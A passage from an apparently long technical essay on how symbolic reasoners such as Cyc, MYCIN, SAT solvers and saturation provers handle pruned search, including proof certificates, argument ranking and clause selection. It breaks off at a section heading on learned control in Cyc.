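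"Unknown" is a safer reply, but the user can't tell from it whether to add a missing fact or to raise the limit and try again. In Cyc, strong arguments on both sides can also leave a question undecided, and a search that stops early may miss the argument that Cyc would have preferred.

Reporting the search settings along with the answer is useful. A 2008 message on the OpenCyc-devel mailing list shows a test query to ResearchCyc with the maximum transformation depth set to "nil", which presumably means no limit. The query was also set to return the number of answers, the time to the first answer and the total time, and it took 13.8 seconds. These settings and measurements make it easier to judge what a failed query means and to repeat it under different conditions, though they are not part of a proof.

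### MYCIN's certainty threshold

MYCIN tried every relevant rule, but it pruned its search by rejecting a rule, without checking the remaining conditions, as soon as it found a condition whose certainty was not above 0.2. This was meant to keep the program from pursuing poorly supported lines of reasoning and asking the physician related questions.

The threshold matters because MYCIN added up evidence from its rules. When a rule's conditions held, MYCIN multiplied the certainty of the weakest condition by the rule's own certainty factor. It then combined two pieces of supporting evidence, *x* and *y*, as *x* + *y*(1 − *x*). Each rule that failed could therefore leave the total slightly lower, even though all the rules that succeeded had done so correctly.

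For an adult with bacterial meningitis who is receiving steroids, Rule 543 gives *E. coli* a certainty of 0.4. If the physician also enters alcoholism with a certainty of only 0.15, Rule 535 would contribute 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03 without the threshold, and the total would be 0.4 + 0.03 × 0.6 = 0.418. With the threshold, Rule 535 fails and the total stays at 0.4. This difference is very unlikely to change a treatment decision, which is the argument for having the threshold.

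However, small contributions can accumulate. Ten independent rules that each contributed 0.03 to the same hypothesis would together give it a certainty of about 0.26, enough to satisfy a condition in another rule. If all ten fail at the threshold, the hypothesis gets no support from them, and the other rule fails too. MYCIN's history tree would show the ten failures and the conditions responsible, but the English text of a rule reads only "the patient is an alcoholic" and omits the number that determines whether this condition is met.

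### What theorem provers report

General theorem provers have a more precise vocabulary for unfinished searches. Many report results in a standard set of terms called the SZS ontology. "Theorem" means that the conclusion follows from the axioms. "CounterSatisfiable" means that it does not follow, because the axioms could all be true while the conclusion was false. "Timeout" and "GaveUp" describe only how the attempt ended and leave open whether the conclusion follows.

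A prover can stop without finding a proof well before its time limit. Many provers gain speed from incomplete strategies, which rule out some inferences that certain proofs need. When such a prover runs out of inferences, a proof may still exist. Vampire, one of the provers that ran on the translated version of ResearchCyc, has a separate message for this outcome, which reports that it found no refutation and that the strategy was incomplete. With a complete strategy and all the axioms, running out of inferences would show that no proof exists.

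Leaving out axioms before the search begins has a similar effect. This is attractive for large knowledge bases because most of their contents are irrelevant to any one question. *Terms, Predicates, Functions, Connectives, Constraints, Sentences, Rules, Rule Macros and Knowledge*, a set of Cycorp lecture slides (Witbrock, 2009), gives the example of showing that no medical doctor is a human infant. The full Cyc knowledge base then had 4 million axioms. The slides compare this with a set of 1,600 relevant axioms and a set of fewer than 100 for a proof checker, and give a speed-up of 1,000 times.

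A common way to choose the axioms is to select those that mention terms in the question, then repeat the process with the terms in the selected axioms. If the question is whether grey wolves are mammals, the first round would select the links from the grey wolf to *Canis* and from *Carnivora* to *Mammalia*, which don't connect. The second round would add the two links in between, and the prover could then find the chain. Real filters need to be more selective, because a term such as "mammal" may appear in thousands of axioms.

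If the filter stopped after the first round, the prover would soon run out of inferences. It could correctly report that the conclusion does not follow from those two links, but not that it does not follow from the knowledge base. A well-designed prover therefore reports that it gave up. Any proof it finds from the selected axioms is also valid for the full set, because in classical logic adding axioms never invalidates a proof.

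Cyc's contexts, or microtheories, can also act as a filter. Cycorp says that for some problems Cyc has, or is given, information that certain microtheories are irrelevant, which reduces the search. Contexts also keep one client's proprietary knowledge out of another client's application, and Cycorp notes that two applications may then answer the same kinds of question with very different proofs. This exclusion is not search control, because the application is not supposed to have that knowledge. When the engine omits a context only to save time, however, the omitted context may turn out to be relevant.

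With default rules, a wrong guess about which facts are relevant can produce a false answer, not just a missing one. Suppose a filter drops only the fact that Pengu is a penguin from the s(CASP) example about birds. The reasoner can then search all the remaining facts and rules, finish well within its time limit, and conclude that Pengu flies. Its status report would show a completed search, so readers would also need the filter's settings in the report to see what might have gone wrong.

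## How Cyc chooses between arguments for and against

A default conclusion can be wrong even when no exception blocks the rule behind it, because another rule may support a different answer. Cyc then has to rank the competing arguments. Its answer depends on which arguments the engine found and how it ranked them, but the chain of steps supporting that answer includes neither the search nor the ranking.

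### Defaults on both sides

Almost everything in Cyc's knowledge base is true only by default. Lenat and Marcus give the example that every person has a biological mother who is a different, older person. Even this rule must have exceptions, or an infinite number of people would already have been born. Lenat and Marcus's examples of the very few statements without exceptions include how to spell a word and what two integers add up to.

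According to Cycorp's *Default true*, users can add an exception to any assertion unless someone has declared that it will never have one. The Cyc Browser, where users inspect the knowledge base, marks default assertions with a yellow ball and assertions that currently have no exceptions with a white one. A reader who sees a yellow ball therefore knows that a counter-argument is possible, but not whether Cyc looked for one.

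Because Cyc has so many defaults, it can typically find several "proofs" of an answer, and sometimes several "disproofs" of it too. Lenat and Marcus put both words in quotation marks because they mean arguments for and against the answer. In classical logic, proving both a statement and its negation would show that the premises were inconsistent, and anything would follow from them. Cyc instead treats the two as competing reasons and tries to decide which is better. "Argument" here means a whole line of reasoning, whereas Cycorp's *Argument* is the stored reason for a single assertion.

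Cyc avoids some conflicts between arguments by keeping inconsistent information in separate contexts. For example, it can name several Jedi in its Star Wars context and answer that there are none in its real-world context, without weighing one answer against the other. Lenat (1998), in *The Dimensions of Context-Space*, expected this separation to reduce how often Cyc had to compare arguments. Cyc still has to compare them when two conflicting defaults apply to the same person in the same context.

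### How Cyc ranks arguments

According to Lenat and Marcus, Cyc gathers all the arguments it can find for and against each answer that has at least one argument. It then applies meta-level rules to decide which arguments to prefer. Cyc has to keep looking after it finds one argument because a later one may be better, whereas the library program could stop at its first proof.

The only preference Lenat and Marcus state as Cyc's own is for more specific arguments over more general ones. This idea was already common in work on default reasoning. Poole (1985), in *On the Comparison of Theories*, describes defaults as generalised knowledge that we want to use only if no more specific knowledge applies, and formalises the preference for the most specific explanation.

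Elsewhere in their paper, Lenat and Marcus list other preferences, but they attribute these to people. Some of them also appear in Lenat's 1998 paper, as examples for a design he was proposing:

| Preference | Lenat (1998) | Lenat and Marcus (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Specific over general | Not among the examples | A rule that Cyc applies |
| Short over long | Possible rule | Something people often do |
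| Expert over novice | Possible rule | Something people often do |
| Constructive over nonconstructive | Possible rule, which might exclude nonconstructive arguments altogether | Something people often do |
| Recent over stale | Not among the examples | Something people often do |

A nonconstructive argument shows that something exists without identifying it. For example, in a building with 367 people, at least two must share a birthday, but the argument does not show which two. A context that excluded such arguments would lose a valid conclusion, although that conclusion would not help a user who needed names.

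Lenat's proposal gave each context its own default set of preferences, made up of two kinds of assertion. One kind ranks arguments, as in this example, where A1 and A2 stand for any two arguments:

(implies (shorter A1 A2) (prefer A1 A2))

The other kind uses the predicate "overrides" to rank the preferences themselves. Suppose a short argument from a novice concludes that a mushroom is safe to eat, and a long argument from an expert concludes that it is poisonous. A preference for short arguments favours "safe", and a preference for experts favours "poisonous". If the preference for experts overrides the other, Cyc answers "poisonous". If someone reversed the override, Cyc would answer "safe", although neither argument would have changed. With no override, the question would stay open, because Lenat's ordering is partial and does not have to rank every pair.

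Preferring shorter arguments would cause another problem in Cyc, because an argument's length depends on what counts as a step. The chain from Austin to the Milky Way has five links, but a module can replace it with one lookup. If Cyc counted that lookup as a single step, adding the module could shorten an argument enough for Cyc to prefer it over a competing one, even though the facts and rules had not changed. Lenat does not define "shorter", so his proposal does not settle how to count the lookup.

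### Fred's language at home

Lenat and Marcus illustrate the ranking with Fred, a Spaniard who lives in Vitoria, a city in the Basque Country. The question is which language he primarily speaks at home. Cyc has three arguments, named here for convenience:

- The Spanish argument: most Spaniards primarily speak Spanish at home, so Fred does too.
- The Basque argument: most residents of Vitoria primarily speak Basque at home, so Fred does too.
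- The rarity argument: comparatively few people speak Basque, so Fred does not speak it at home.

The premise about Vitoria is hypothetical, since most people in the real city speak Spanish at home. Given that premise, Cyc prefers the Basque argument to the other two. The rarity argument directly contradicts the Basque argument. The Spanish argument conflicts with it only if we also assume that a person has just one primary language at home.

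Preferring the more specific argument makes sense even when the general one rests on a larger majority. Suppose 95% of Spaniards primarily speak Spanish at home, and 60% of Vitoria's residents primarily speak Basque. The second figure is the better guide for someone known to live in Vitoria, because the first mostly describes people who live elsewhere.

Comparing the arguments also takes reasoning. The Basque argument is more specific than the rarity argument because every resident of Vitoria is a person. But not every resident of Vitoria is a Spaniard, so the residents are not a subset of the group in the Spanish argument. To compare those two arguments, Cyc would need further knowledge, perhaps that Vitoria is in Spain and that people who live in Spanish cities are usually Spaniards. Lenat and Marcus do not spell out this step. An engine that found all three arguments but missed this connection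 might be unable to choose between Spanish and Basque.

Two hypothetical runs of the example illustrate the effect of a time limit. Both use the same facts, default rules and preference for specific arguments.

In one run, the engine finds all three arguments, ranks the Basque argument highest and answers "Basque". Its trace is:

1. Fred lives in Vitoria.
2. By default, residents of Vitoria primarily speak Basque at home.
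3. Fred primarily speaks Basque at home (from 1 and 2).

In the other run, the engine finds the Spanish argument and then exhausts its budget. It has no rival to compare, so it answers "Spanish" and prints:

1. Fred is a Spaniard.
2. By default, Spaniards primarily speak Spanish at home.
3. Fred primarily speaks Spanish at home (from 1 and 2).

This trace is as valid as the other, since each applies a default rule to a stored fact. A reader who checked every line of the Spanish trace would find nothing wrong, because its only fault is that a better argument exists.

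With a little more time, the engine might still have answered "Spanish". If it had also found the rarity argument before stopping, it would have had one argument for Spanish, one against Basque and none for Basque. "Spanish" would have looked better supported, although the next argument would have overturned it. If the engine had found the Basque argument first, even the smaller budget would have produced the preferred answer. As in the library example, the order matters because the limit cuts the search short.

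Lenat and Marcus do not explain what Cyc does if its budget runs out while it is still gathering arguments. It could suspend the query without answering or give the best answer so far. The second option is much better suited to an application that must reply within a quarter of a second.

If Cyc later resumed the search and found the Basque argument, it would have to change its answer. Lenat and Marcus want a trustworthy AI to be able to revise earlier answers, tell people about the revision when the matter is critical, and explain why the answer changed. The two traces would not be enough to explain the change, because a reader comparing them might think that Fred had moved to Vitoria between the two answers, when Cyc's knowledge base had contained his address all along.

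### The losing arguments

Lenat and Marcus claim that Cyc can give a complete trace of "each pro- and con- argument it makes". If so, Cyc can show the reasoning behind the Spanish and rarity arguments as well as the Basque one, provided it found them. But the claim covers the facts and rules used within each argument. Cyc applies its preference for specific arguments afterwards, so a system could fully meet the claim without showing the rule that decided the answer.

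Even if Cyc can trace a losing argument, it may not display it with the answer. Under Cycorp's definition, a justification only has to show why an inference returned its answer. For "Basque", the obvious supports are Fred's address and the rule about Vitoria. The preference rule arguably belongs there too, since Cyc might not have returned this answer without it. Cycorp's definition would allow the preference rule to be included if it is an assertion, but does not require it. Cycorp also does not mention how arguments were ranked in its public description of the inference browser.

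The published examples do not settle the matter. Reed's sample explanation of why a dog has fur gives only the supporting chain and does not mention hairless breeds. But he wrote it to illustrate a simple inference about classes, and there may have been no opposing argument to show. A justification from a current version of Cyc for a question like Fred's would be much better evidence.

Seeing the losing arguments would help readers. If someone from Vitoria sees the Basque trace and knows that its second line is false, they can conclude from the trace alone only that this argument fails. If the display included the Spanish argument, they could also see what Cyc would probably answer once someone corrected the premise. Lenat and Marcus say that some questions, such as which car to buy, may have no clear objective answer. For these questions, the arguments on each side may be more useful than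 the verdict.

Other designs record the conflict. In *Justification and Defeat*, the philosopher John Pollock describes an inference graph whose links show how the reasoning proceeds from node to node. He adds "defeat links" from nodes to the nodes they defeat, and defines a justified belief as an undefeated node. A graph for Fred could include both the Spanish and the Basque conclusions, with a defeat link from Basque to Spanish. The link would show which conclusion defeated the other, but the graph would need a note to explain that specificity was the reason.

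Pollock's graph would be less help in the run that stopped early, because it would contain the Spanish conclusion with no defeat link pointing to it, just as it would if a complete search had found no rival.

### Displaying the preference rules

One reply is that Cyc's preference rules can be inspected, because they are written in CycL like any other knowledge, and Cyc can translate CycL into English. Cyc's design gives this view good support. Guha (1990), in *The Representation of Defaults in Cyc*, explains that the best way to prefer one default to another was likely to change from time to time, so the developers handled these preferences explicitly in the knowledge base and kept the underlying logic simple. Lenat's "prefer" and "overrides" assertions follow the same approach.

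This is an advantage over a comparison hidden in program code, because a user who can find the rule about specificity can read it, disagree with it and perhaps change it. Cyc can also record who entered the rule and when, as it can for other assertions. Lenat was not certain, however, that preferences belonged in the knowledge base. He suggested that they might depend more on how people would use the knowledge, in which case they might be better as a parameter of the application. A parameter is not an assertion, so Cyc would need another way to include it in an explanation.

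Even when the preference "Prefer the more specific argument" is an assertion, printing it explains the answer "Basque" only to a reader who can also see the Spanish argument and why Cyc considered it less specific. If several preferences conflicted, the reader would also need to see which one overrode the others. For Fred, all of this might fit into a few sentences, but for a question with dozens of arguments on each side, Cyc would have to select the comparisons that mattered, as it already does with the steps of a long argument.

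Cyc records who entered a preference, but this doesn't show whether the preference is a good one. Besnard and Hunter, writing about logical argumentation, accept that ranking information by the reliability of its source can resolve conflicts, but point out that the problem then becomes how to rank the sources. Someone has to know which sources are reliable and find a way to check this, and a source may be reliable on one subject and not on another. For example, a rule that favours experts could be right about mushrooms but wrong about which language Fred speaks at home, because his neighbours know that better than a professor of linguistics does.

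The reply works best for the run that found all three arguments, because Cyc used a preference there and could display it. In the run that stopped early, Cyc had only one argument, so it had nothing to rank. Printing every preference rule in the knowledge base would not reveal that the Basque argument was missing. The user would need to know that Cyc was still searching for arguments when it reached its resource limit. CycL could express this, but Cyc would have to record it and include it with the answer.

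## Certificates that account for pruned branches

When Cyc runs out of time before finding the Basque argument, its trace for "Spanish" doesn't show that the search was cut short. Some other programs record why it was safe to drop each branch, in a form that a second program can check.

### A witness with every answer

*Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) defines a certifying algorithm as one that returns each output with a certificate, or "witness", proving that no bug has corrupted it. The user supplies an input *x* and receives an output *y* and a witness *w*. A checker, usually a much simpler program, then accepts or rejects *x*, *y* and *w* together. If it accepts them, the user can rely on *y* without trusting the program that produced it.

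McConnell and colleagues first consider the problem of colouring the points of a network red and green so that every line joins a red point to a green one. The witness is the colouring itself if one exists, and otherwise a closed loop with an odd number of lines. For instance, three children who have all quarrelled with one another cannot be split into two peaceful teams. Anyone can see this without knowing the theorem that every network that can't be coloured this way contains an odd loop. McConnell and colleagues stress that the user needs to understand why the witness proves the answer, as well as having a simple checker.

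The algorithm colours an arbitrary point first and works outwards. In a network with several odd loops, a different starting point may produce a different loop. Either loop is a valid witness, but it doesn't show where the algorithm started.

A witness could also have prevented the error about grey wolves, in which a program stopped after three links and concluded that no grey wolf is a mammal. Suppose a program reports that no chain of links leads from the grey wolf to birds. Its witness could be the list of all the groups it reached: the grey wolf, *Canis*, *Canidae*, *Carnivora* and *Mammalia*. The checker would confirm that the list includes the grey wolf but not birds, and that no stored link leads from a group on the list to one outside it. These facts rule out a chain of any length. The program that stopped after three links could list only the first four groups, and the checker would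 reject that list because a stored link leads from *Carnivora* to *Mammalia*.

### How a SAT solver proves that there is no solution

A SAT solver works on clauses, which are lists of alternatives. At least one alternative in each clause must hold. If the solver finds true and false values that satisfy every clause, anyone can check them. But *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) points out that the answer "unsatisfiable" gives the user nothing to inspect. A faulty solver might have dropped the one branch that contained a solution.

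Solvers can therefore write a proof log as they run. The annual SAT competitions have required one for over a decade, according to Anders, Bogaerts and colleagues (2025), in *Faster Certified Symmetry Breaking Using Orders With Auxiliary Variables*. Philipp illustrates such a log with four clauses:

1. *x* or *y*
2. *x* or not *y*
3. not *x* or *y*
4. not *x* or not *y*

The solver assumes "not *x*". Clause 1 then forces *y* to be true, which violates clause 2. The assumption has led to a contradiction, so the solver learns *x* and adds it as a fifth clause. With *x* true, clause 3 forces *y* to be true, and this violates clause 4. This time there was no assumption to withdraw, so the formula itself is contradictory. The solver records this as the empty clause, which has no alternatives and which nothing can satisfy. The log contains two lines:

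5. *x* (from 1 and 2)
6. the empty clause (from 5, 3 and 4)

Line 5 of the log shows why the solver need not return to the pruned branch "not *x*". To check a line, the checker assumes the opposite of the new clause and applies earlier clauses until it reaches a contradiction. This is called reverse unit propagation. Logs in the LRAT format list the clauses to use in order, whereas with the older DRAT format the checker has to search for them.

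Neither line records why the solver tried *x* first. The formula is symmetric in *x* and *y*, so the solver could instead have assumed "not *y*", learned *y* from clauses 1 and 3, and reached the final contradiction through clauses 2 and 4. It may have chosen *x* because *x* came first in the file, because *x* had the highest score on some measure, or at random, and the log would be the same in each case.

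A log can also omit work that the solver did. *Scaling Zero Knowledge UNSAT Verification via Normalized Chaining* (2026) describes how the tool DRAT-trim shortens proofs by removing clauses that are irrelevant to the final contradiction. Suppose the four clauses were part of a formula with thousands of others, and the solver worked on the others for an hour before it tried *x*. After trimming, the log could still consist of the same two lines.

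Certificates are also possible for programs with negation as failure. A solver for answer set programs has to reject conclusions that support only each other. For example, neither *p* nor *q* follows from "*p* if *q*" and "*q* if *p*". Philipp used AI coding agents to make the solver clingo log these rejections as separate steps, alongside the clauses it learned. Two checkers accepted the proofs from all but 31 of 15,693 runs with options that the log format supports. When such a proof shows that a program has no answer set, the user doesn't have to assume that the solver searched everywhere.

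### Pruning by cost

A solver that searches for an optimal solution also drops branches that cannot improve on the best one found so far. VeriPB, a proof format with its own checker, can justify this pruning because it expresses everything as inequalities between whole numbers. Each variable is 1 if true and 0 if false, so the clause "*x* or *y*" becomes *x* + *y* ≥ 1. A proof may add inequalities, multiply them by positive whole numbers, or divide them and round up.

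*Certified Branch-and-Bound MaxSAT Solving (Extended Version)* (Vandesande, Coll and Bogaerts, 2025) gives an example in which a solution costs 3*x*₁ + 5*x*₂ + 5*x*₃ + 6*x*₄. One can think of the *x* variables as four items to buy. The solver has already found a solution that costs 7 and is exploring a branch in which *y*₁ and *y*₂ are both true. It finds that *y*₁ requires item 1 or item 2, which costs at least 3, and that *y*₂ requires item 3 or item 4, which costs at least 5. Every solution in this branch therefore costs at least 8, so the solver can skip all 16 combinations of the four items.

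The proof writes ȳ₁ for 1 − *y*₁, which is 1 when *y*₁ is false:

1. ȳ₁ + *x*₁ + *x*₂ ≥ 1 (*y*₁ requires item 1 or 2)
2. ȳ₂ + *x*₃ + *x*₄ ≥ 1 (*y*₂ requires item 3 or 4)
3. 3ȳ₁ + 3*x*₁ + 3*x*₂ + 5ȳ₂ + 5*x*₃ + 5*x*₄ ≥ 8 (three times line 1 plus five times line 2)
4. 3*x*₁ + 5*x*₂ + 5*x*₃ + 6*x*₄ ≤ 6 (a better solution costs at most 6)
5. 3*x*₁ + 3*x*₂ + 5*x*₃ + 5*x*₄ ≤ 6 (from line 4, with two costs reduced)
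6. 3ȳ₁ + 5ȳ₂ ≥ 2 (from lines 3 and 5)
7. ȳ₁ + ȳ₂ ≥ 1 (line 6 divided by 5 and rounded up)

The last line means that no better solution has both *y*₁ and *y*₂ true. The checker confirms lines 1 and 2 by reverse unit propagation and the rest by arithmetic. It accepts line 4 because the log includes the solution with objective value 7, which the checker has tested against the constraints.

The proof does not record how the solver found the two requirements or why it was trying *y*₁ and *y*₂ together. The solver finds the requirements by setting items to "not bought" one at a time until it reaches a contradiction, and a different order might produce different requirements.

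The certificate also does not show that the answer is unique. The solver would also have dropped the branch if its solutions had all cost 7 or more, since none would have been an improvement. A user who receives a certified optimum of 7 knows that no solution costs less, but not whether others cost the same.

### Pruning by symmetry and dominance

Solvers can also save time by ignoring solutions that are mirror images of others. Bogaerts, Gocht and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Dominance and Symmetry Breaking for Combinatorial Optimisation*, introduce the difficulty with the Crystal Maze puzzle. The player places the numbers 1 to 8 in eight circles so that no two linked circles hold consecutive numbers. The circles A to H are in rows of two, four and two, and this is one solution:

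```
    3  5
 7  1  8  2
    4  6
```

Flipping the puzzle top to bottom swaps A with G. Flipping it left to right swaps A with B and C with F. Replacing every number *n* by 9 − *n* also turns one solution into another. A solver could use any of these symmetries to reduce its search by requiring A < G, A < B or A ≤ 4, respectively. Bogaerts and colleagues ask whether these requirements are still valid when combined.

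Some requirements that are safe on their own are unsafe in combination. Requiring C < F is safe alone because of the left-to-right flip, and requiring A ≤ 4 is also safe alone. But the puzzle has only four solutions, the one above and its flips, and in the two where A is 3 or 4, C is 7 and F is 2. A solver that imposed both requirements would wrongly report that the puzzle has no solution.

VeriPB guards against this with a rule based on dominance, where one solution dominates another if it is better in some fixed order. For each added requirement, the log contains a method for turning any solution that violates it into a better one. The checker confirms that the method respects the original constraints and always produces an improvement. Suppose that a solution is better if the number in A is smaller. If A is above 4, replacing every *n* by 9 − *n* makes A smaller. If A is greater than G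 or B, one of the flips makes it smaller. All three requirements can therefore be added together safely. For the requirement C < F, however, the flip would change A from 3 to 5 in the solution above, so the checker would reject the requirement.

Applying one recipe may produce a solution that violates another requirement. That solution can be improved in turn, and because A gets smaller each time, the process must end with a solution that satisfies all the requirements. The checker never has to carry out this process. The method also works for problems with no cost to minimise, since any fixed ordering of the solutions will do.

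A branch pruned in this way may contain valid solutions. The certificate guarantees only that if the problem has a solution, at least one optimal solution remains. With all three requirements applied, the solver finds just one of the puzzle's four solutions, which is enough for a user who wants to know whether the puzzle can be solved but not for one who wants all four.

### What logging costs

Checking a SAT solver's proof is now fast. *Scaling Zero Knowledge UNSAT Verification via Normalized Chaining* reports that checking an LRAT proof can take less time than solving the problem did. Philipp tested checkers on 206 SAT proofs totalling 21 GB, the largest being 4.6 GB. On the larger proofs, a formally verified checker was about as fast as the unverified checker lrat-trim, and with eight threads it took 38% of lrat-trim's time. He ran these tests on one laptop that was also doing other work,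 so the timings are only a rough guide.

VeriPB proofs cover more kinds of pruning but take much longer to check. Three projects from 2025 measured the overhead in optimisation. Vandesande and colleagues tested the pruning by cost described above. *Certifying Pareto-Optimality in Multi-Objective Maximum Satisfiability* (2025) covers problems with several objectives to minimise at once. *Efficient and Reliable Hitting-Set Computations for the Implicit Hitting Set Approach* (2025) covers a method that solves a series of smaller optimisation problems.

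| Source | Extra solving time | Checking time relative to solving time |
|---|---|---|
| *Efficient and Reliable Hitting-Set Computations for the Implicit Hitting Set Approach* | 10.7% (median) | 5.9 times (median) |
| *Certifying Pareto-Optimality in Multi-Objective Maximum Satisfiability* | 14% to 29% (averages for different algorithms) | About 10 to 30 times (average) |
| Vandesande and colleagues | 19% (median) | 42.9 times (median) |

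Writing the log usually takes an acceptable amount of time, although Vandesande and colleagues found that it multiplied the solving time by more than 4.6 for a tenth of their problems. Checking is the bigger obstacle. The checker confirmed 485 of their 695 proofs but left the rest unconfirmed because it reached the ten-hour time limit on 202 and ran out of memory on 8. They consider checking too slow for practical use, and suggest listing the clauses needed for each step, as LRAT does.

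The size of a log depends heavily on how the reasoning is expressed. VeriPB's original method for symmetries needed an inequality whose coefficients doubled with each variable, so that with 100 variables the largest had 30 digits. The space needed grows with the square of the number of variables. Anders and colleagues replaced the large numbers with extra variables, which makes the growth linear. On 982 problems from SAT competitions, the new method produced logs for all of them, and VeriPB could check 893. The old method produced logs for 930, of which VeriPB could check 806. These figures cover only the symmetry requirements, not the search that follows.

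In the work on hitting sets, logging also revealed that the commercial solver Gurobi had wrongly claimed an optimal result nine times, on four problems. Philipp reports defects in three proof checkers, including DRAT-trim. One safeguard is to prove the checker correct. *PBLean* (2026) uses the proof assistant Lean to do this for a checker of VeriPB proofs, which verified a proof of about 63,000 lines in about three and a half minutes. But a certificate applies only to the constraints that the solver received. If someone translated the original problem into the wrong constraints, the checker would accept a correct proof about a different problem.

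### The Pythagorean triples proof

The best-known large proof of this kind concerns Pythagorean triples, whole numbers such as 3, 4 and 5 for which *a*² + *b*² = *c*². Ronald Graham had offered $100 for settling whether the whole numbers can be divided into two parts so that neither contains a triple. *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (Heule, Kullmann and Marek, 2016) proved that they cannot. The numbers from 1 to 7,824 can be divided this way, but adding 7,825 makes it impossible.

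The encoding uses one variable for each number, true for one part and false for the other. Each triple gives two clauses. For 3, 4 and 5, one clause requires at least one of the numbers to be in the first part, and the other requires at least one to be in the second. The program that generates these clauses is 19 lines long, so a person can check it. Because the two parts are interchangeable, the solver could put 2,520, the number that occurs in the most clauses, in the first part without losing generality.

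Heule and colleagues then split the problem into a million cases, each fixing between 12 and 49 variables, and solved the cases separately. Overlooking a case would have pruned a branch without justification, so the proof also had to show that the million cases covered every possibility. The complete proof took up almost 200 terabytes, or 14 terabytes after compression. Heule and colleagues instead published a 68-gigabyte file of the splits they had used, from which a solver can regenerate the proof in about 13,000 hours of processor time. Checking the proof takes another 16,000 hours.

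People disagree about whether such a proof gives anyone understanding. Heule and colleagues themselves state the case that it doesn't, describing solver proofs as, from a human point of view, "a giant heap of random information" with no direct understanding involved. They contrast these with computer-checked proofs such as that of the Kepler conjecture, where mathematicians had constructed the core of the argument. In the proof's defence, nobody had known that the limit existed, and a reader can be more certain of a machine-checked result than of many handwritten ones. There may also be no shorter proof, as Heule and colleagues leave open whether a human-readable proof exists or whether their enormous division into cases is the best possible.

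Their analysis partly explains why the limit is 7,825. Once 2,520 is in the first part, 2,304 of the numbers up to 7,824 can go in only one part. Both 5,180 and 5,865 must go in the first part, and since 5,180² + 5,865² = 7,825², the number 7,825 cannot go there. Both 625 and 7,800 must go in the second part, and since 625² + 7,800² = 7,825², it cannot go there either. A person can check this argument in a minute, but the claim that those four numbers have fixed places still rests on the computation.

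The search time depended on which variables the solver split on. To choose one, the solver tentatively set each candidate to true and then to false, and measured how much each value simplified the formula. Heule and colleagues estimated that the search would take about 300,000 hours of processor time with the standard settings. After they adjusted the settings by hand, it took about 35,000 hours, or roughly two days on 800 processors. By their estimate, the standard settings would have needed about 16 days on the same processors, so the solver would not have finished within a one-week limit.

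The 68-gigabyte file records where the solver split the problem, which is a large part of the search control, but not the scores that led to those splits. A fuller log could include the scores, and a checker could recompute each one to confirm that the solver followed its formula. But the formula contains three constants, which Heule and colleagues set to 8, 550 and 25 because those values made the search faster. Other values would have led to a different and equally valid proof, so a checker cannot test whether these values are correct.

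## Learned search guidance in symbolic provers

Heule and colleagues adjusted their solver by hand to finish the Pythagorean triples proof sooner. Developers of other symbolic systems have guided search with machine learning, using records of earlier searches to train models on which steps tended to be useful. Much of this work concerns saturation provers, where most of the search control consists of choosing which clause to process next, a choice the prover makes thousands of times.

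### Picking the next clause

A saturation prover negates the statement it has to prove and searches for a contradiction, as in the proof about the smiling parent. Its clauses are like a SAT solver's, except that they can contain variables, so the prover may never run out of new consequences to derive.

Most leading provers, including E and Vampire, use a version of the given-clause algorithm. The prover keeps one set of waiting clauses and one set of processed clauses, and repeats three steps:

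1. Pick one waiting clause and move it to the processed set.
2. Combine it with the processed clauses wherever an inference rule applies.
3. Put the results among the waiting clauses.

It also simplifies clauses and deletes redundant ones. The order in which such a prover picks clauses is generally considered its most important choice, according to *Some Experiments with Twee-Style Goal-Directedness* (2026), by developers of E.

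Provers usually pick the next clause by size and age. The size, or weight, of a clause is the number of symbols in it. For example, *mul*(*x*, *y*) = *mul*(*y*, *x*) has six, not counting the equals sign. Small clauses tend to be more general, and the empty clause has no symbols. Picking the oldest clause first spreads the search evenly.

Suppose five clauses are waiting. A arrived first and has 9 symbols, B has 4, C has 7, D has 3, and E, the newest, has 5. If no new clauses arrive, the prover picks them in these orders:

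| Rule for picking | Order | Are A and B both processed after three picks? |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest first | D, B, E, C, A | No |
| Oldest first | A, B, C, D, E | Yes |
| Two by size, then one by age | D, B, A, E, C | Yes |

If the proof consists of combining A with B and the prover may make only three picks, the prover finds the proof under every rule except the first. In practice, new clauses arrive constantly, and if enough of them are small, A might never be picked under the first rule. Making some picks by age prevents this.

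Schulz and Möhrmann (2016), in *Performance of Clause Selection Heuristics for Saturation-Based Theorem Proving*, tested 14 clause selection rules in E on 13,774 provable problems, with 300 seconds for each. Picking clauses by age alone solved 35.8%, and the best rule that used only size solved 38.8%. Picking ten clauses by size for every one by age solved 53.6%. A mixture of five measures, found by an automated search, solved 61.2%.

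The rules that picked by size alone and by age alone solved 6,329 different problems between them, while the ten-to-one mixture solved 7,385. At least 1,056 problems therefore needed both kinds of pick to be solved in time.

### How much of the search reaches the proof

Like the library program's failed branches, clauses that the prover selected but did not need are not part of the proof. *Improving ENIGMA-Style Clause Selection While Learning From History* (2021) defines a proof as the smallest part of a derivation that accounts for the empty clause.

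Gaps in the numbering of a printed proof can show that the prover did other work, but not what that work was. *Lean on Vampire Proofs* (Bodingbauer, Hajdu and colleagues, 2026) gives a simplified Vampire proof that a group is commutative if combining any element with itself gives the identity. The proof has 15 lines, but the last is numbered 250 because Vampire numbers its clauses and formulas as it goes. Line 160 states that *mul*(*x*, *y*) = *mul*(*y*, *x*), which directly contradicts the negated goal in line 8. Vampire combines these two lines in line 249, and none of the 88 numbers between 160 and 249 appears in the proof.

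Schulz and Möhrmann measured this waste with the "given-clause utilization ratio", the share of picked clauses that end up in the proof. A prover that picks 50 clauses and uses five of them has a ratio of 0.1. *Learning Guided Automated Reasoning* (2024) points out that a perfect rule, with a ratio of 1, would eliminate search. Schulz and Möhrmann compared four rules on about 2,000 non-trivial problems that all four solved. The ratios were low even on these relatively easy problems, and better rules had higher ratios.

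The ratio understates the waste because it leaves out clauses the prover generated but never selected. In Schulz and Möhrmann's setting, about 30 million clauses could remain unselected after 300 seconds.

*Interactive Visualization of Saturation Attempts in Vampire* (2020) describes SatVis, a tool that shows unused clauses. It reconstructs the waiting and processed sets from a run of Vampire, so a user can investigate why Vampire never picked a clause they expected to see in the proof. Like Cyc's inference browser, it also works for failed attempts. It displays only clauses that helped to derive a processed clause, because nobody could read all the inferences in a reasonable time.

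### Learned control in Cyc

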